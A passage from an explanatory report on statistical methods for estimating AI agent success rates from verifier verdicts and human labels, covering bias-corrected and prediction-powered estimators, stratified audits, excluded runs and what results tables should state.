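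An estimate from human labels alone can be inaccurate if the sample has too many easy tasks, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate can be inaccurate if the verifier does unusually badly or well on the sample. The tuned estimate is a compromise with the smallest error on average, though it is not the best in either row.

### Comparing the precision of the estimates

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side. It is the square root of the variance. With m labelled and n unlabelled runs, the formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper are approximately:

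| Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | t(1 − t)/m |
| Rogan-Gladen | [p(1 − p)/n + ((1 − t)q0(1 − q0) + t·q1(1 − q1))/m] / (q0 + q1 − 1)² |
| Prediction-powered | p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − t)(1 − q0) + t(1 − q1) − (t − p)²]/m |
| Tuned | t(1 − t)/m + λ²p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m) − 2λt(q1 − p)/m |

For the stronger agent, the prediction-powered variance is 0.2356/800 + (0.08 + 0.06 − 0.0004)/100 = 0.00169, and its square root is 0.041. The same calculation for every method and both agents, each with 100 labelled outputs of its own, gives these standard errors:

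| Estimate | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| Tuned | 0.037 | 0.033 |

For the stronger agent, the tuned estimate has a margin of about 7 points either way. To reach that precision with human labels alone, the team would have to label about 180 outputs instead of 100. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is only as precise as 80 labels would be without any verifier. For the weaker agent, even plain prediction-powered inference does slightly worse than ignoring the verifier, and only the tuned version helps. (These figures treat the 900 outputs as a sample from a larger stream of work.)

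Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the rule of thumb that, with plenty of unlabelled data, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the automatic and human scores. They derive it for comparisons of two translation systems, but the same calculation works for a single agent. The verifier's verdicts on the stronger agent have a correlation of 0.71 with the truth, so they could save at most about half of the human labels.

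Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data, prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that no standard method is more precise than its tuned version for yes-or-no verdicts. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. With two LLM judges, three pairs of models and 10% of the human votes as labels, the tuned version's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so wide that they give almost no information. Uncorrected intervals missed the true win rate every time in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

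The Rogan-Gladen correction is therefore worth using only with a very good verifier or when labels are reused. Lee and colleagues calculated that if a verifier's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited free verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier, even the older GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

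*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on exam questions. The study paired eight models as answerers and judges. The correction needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a second benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 had answered 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. The comparison did not include the prediction-powered methods.

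### Too few labels to tune

The tuned version's advantage is proven for large samples but may not hold in small ones, because the team has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed scores, the tuned estimate beats human labels alone only if the correlation between verdicts and labels exceeds 1/√(m − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100. Yes-or-no verdicts follow this rule only roughly, but a verifier with a correlation of 0.71 is well above both thresholds.

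The reported intervals are a greater concern because, when the same labels are used to set λ and produce the estimate, the usual calculation always gives a narrower interval than human labels alone, even if the estimate is no better. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than those from human labels alone. Mani and colleagues recommend tuning on one half of the labels and estimating on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. This raises the required correlation to about 0.35 with 20 labels, but the intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

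Too few unlabelled runs can also cancel the benefit. In one test in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, only 1,000 cases were unlabelled, and the plain version needed 869 labels to establish a result that took 652 with human labels alone.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias to reduce random error. They estimate the agent's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. On data sets of toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Doing it separately for groups of cases with similar judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, which lowers the typical error by only about a sixth. If the range is wrong, the resulting bias can remain however many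 verdicts the team collects.

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so the standard errors don't include disagreement between annotators.

### When people review mainly the uncertain runs

Most human labels come from escalated runs, which are not a random sample. Suppose a verifier sorts 900 outputs into three groups, and people review every output in the uncertain group plus 50 chosen at random from each of the other two.

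| Verdict | Outputs | Reviewed | Correct among those reviewed | Estimated correct in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident pass | 500 | 50 | 45 | 450 |
| Confident failure | 250 | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| Uncertain | 150 | 150 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 900 | 250 | 130 | 555 |

The success rate among the reviewed outputs is 130 out of 250, or 52%, which is too low because the sample contains so many uncertain cases. Trusting the confident verdicts and adding the reviewed successes gives 500 + 80 = 580, or 64.4%, but this counts about 50 wrong outputs as successes and leaves out about 25 correct ones.

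The stratified estimate scales each group's result up to the size of the group:

estimate = Σ (group's share of all outputs) × (success rate among its reviewed outputs)

This gives 555 out of 900, or 61.7%. Weighting each reviewed output by the number of outputs it represents gives the same result, with a weight of 10 for a confident pass, 5 for a confident failure and 1 for an uncertain case. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) applies the same principle to audits in which each case has its own known chance of selection, weighting each case by one divided by that chance. Very small chances produce very large weights, so a few reviewed cases can dominate the estimate.

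Choi and colleagues give the variance of a stratified estimate. With w for a group's share of all N outputs, N_j for its size, n_j for the number reviewed and s_j for the success rate among them, it is

variance = Σ w² × (1 − n_j/N_j) × s_j(1 − s_j)/(n_j − 1)

People reviewed every output in the uncertain group, so it adds nothing to the standard error. The other two groups give a standard error of 0.025, so the 95% interval runs from about 511 to 599 correct outputs. The shortcut's estimate of 580 lies inside this interval, but only because its two mistakes partly cancel. If an update to the agent reduced the share of correct outputs among the confident passes from 90% to 70%, the stratified estimate would fall to about 455, but the shortcut would still give 580.

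Without any audits of the confident groups, the reviewers would have found 80 correct outputs, and any number of the other 750 could also be correct. Their labels would therefore only place the total between 80 and 830.

Reviewing every uncertain case works well for settling individual verdicts, but it is an inefficient way to estimate the overall rate. A plain random sample of 250 outputs would have almost the same standard error, about 0.026. Reviewing roughly 125 confident passes, 62 confident failures and 63 uncertain cases instead would reduce it to about 0.018. Choi and colleagues found that splitting reviews evenly between groups can make the estimate less accurate. With 200 labels for GPT-5.5's exam answers, dividing the labels equally between confidence groups gave a typical error of 4.6 points, because most of the answers were in the high-confidence group. Dividing them in proportion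 to group size gave 2.5 points.

A team that doesn't want to calculate weights can keep its random audits separate from its targeted ones. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) checked labels that an agent assigned to software records. Its auditors reviewed 293 random records and all 35 with a low-confidence label, ten of which were already in the random sample. The paper used only the random sample to estimate how reliable the unaudited labels were.

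### What the denominator leaves out

Even a well-corrected rate can mislead if it leaves out some runs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), in an analysis of Terminal-Bench results, excludes runs that failed because of the test infrastructure, about 27% of the total. It keeps timeouts and grades whatever the agent left behind, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts pass. If an agent lost 27% of its runs to infrastructure failures and passed 60% of the rest, its success rate over all runs could have been anywhere from 44% to 71%. It is reasonable not to count a server crash as an agent's failure, but readers need to know how many runs were excluded to judge how much the rate could change.

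*Group of Skills* (2026) also excludes infrastructure failures but counts timeouts as failures, and reports both attempted and valid runs. *EverydayBench* (2026) excludes runs interrupted by a timeout or an execution failure and retries until one finishes cleanly, which could hide that an agent often fails to finish. *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026) gives a score of zero to every declared task without a valid result, whatever the cause.

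*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that maintain computer infrastructure, retries a run only if the environment fails before the agent starts. After that, every run counts, and a run scores zero if the agent damages the environment so badly that the verifier can't run, so an agent can't get a second attempt by breaking its environment.

Excluding a task is easier to justify when the verifier could not have passed correct work. *AOS-Bench* (2026) removed eleven tasks for this reason. In ten of them, the grader needed a testing program that was missing from the container the agent had used. Some reference solutions installed the program, so running the grader on those solutions had not revealed the problem.

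### What a results table should state

Suppose the 900 outputs in the stratified example came from 1,000 attempted tasks, and the other 100 runs ended without an output. A complete report could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 1,000, one run each, with no exclusions or reruns |
| Execution success | 900 (90%) |
| Verified success, estimated | 555 (55.5%), with a 95% interval from 51% to 60% |
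| Verifier's error rates on confident verdicts | 5% of correct outputs rejected, 18% of wrong outputs passed |
| Outputs reviewed by people | 250, of which 100 drawn at random and 150 uncertain |
| Unresolved cases | None |

Dividing by the 900 outputs instead of the 1,000 tasks would have raised the verified rate to 61.7%. Each error rate is based on only five mistakes in an audited group of 50, so the error rates also need uncertainty intervals.

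If reviewers had left 20 of the uncertain cases undetermined, the report should give both the rate with all 20 counted as failures (55.5%) and the rate with all 20 counted as successes (57.5%). *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) lists reruns, excluded runs and runs without a usable grade separately for each agent. Its two graders disagreed on most of the runs without a usable grade. *Transect* (2026), a tool for examining long agent runs, likewise counts reviews without a usable verdict separately. It also warns that the error rate isn't necessarily low just because review changed few labels, since the reviewing model may have agreed with a mistake.

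The report should also explain what the interval covers. The interval in the table is for the agent's success rate on these 1,000 tasks. Its success rate on new tasks would be less certain. If the agent attempts tasks more than once, the interval should come from resampling whole tasks, as in *AOS-Bench*. When comparing two agents on the same tasks, the resampling should keep each task's two results together so that differences in task difficulty cancel out.

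Few results are reported this fully. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In a checklist, Fiedler asks authors to state whether a rate is raw or corrected, which method they used, and whether the agents shared one set of labels. When J is low or differs between agents, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the estimator that gives the most favourable result.
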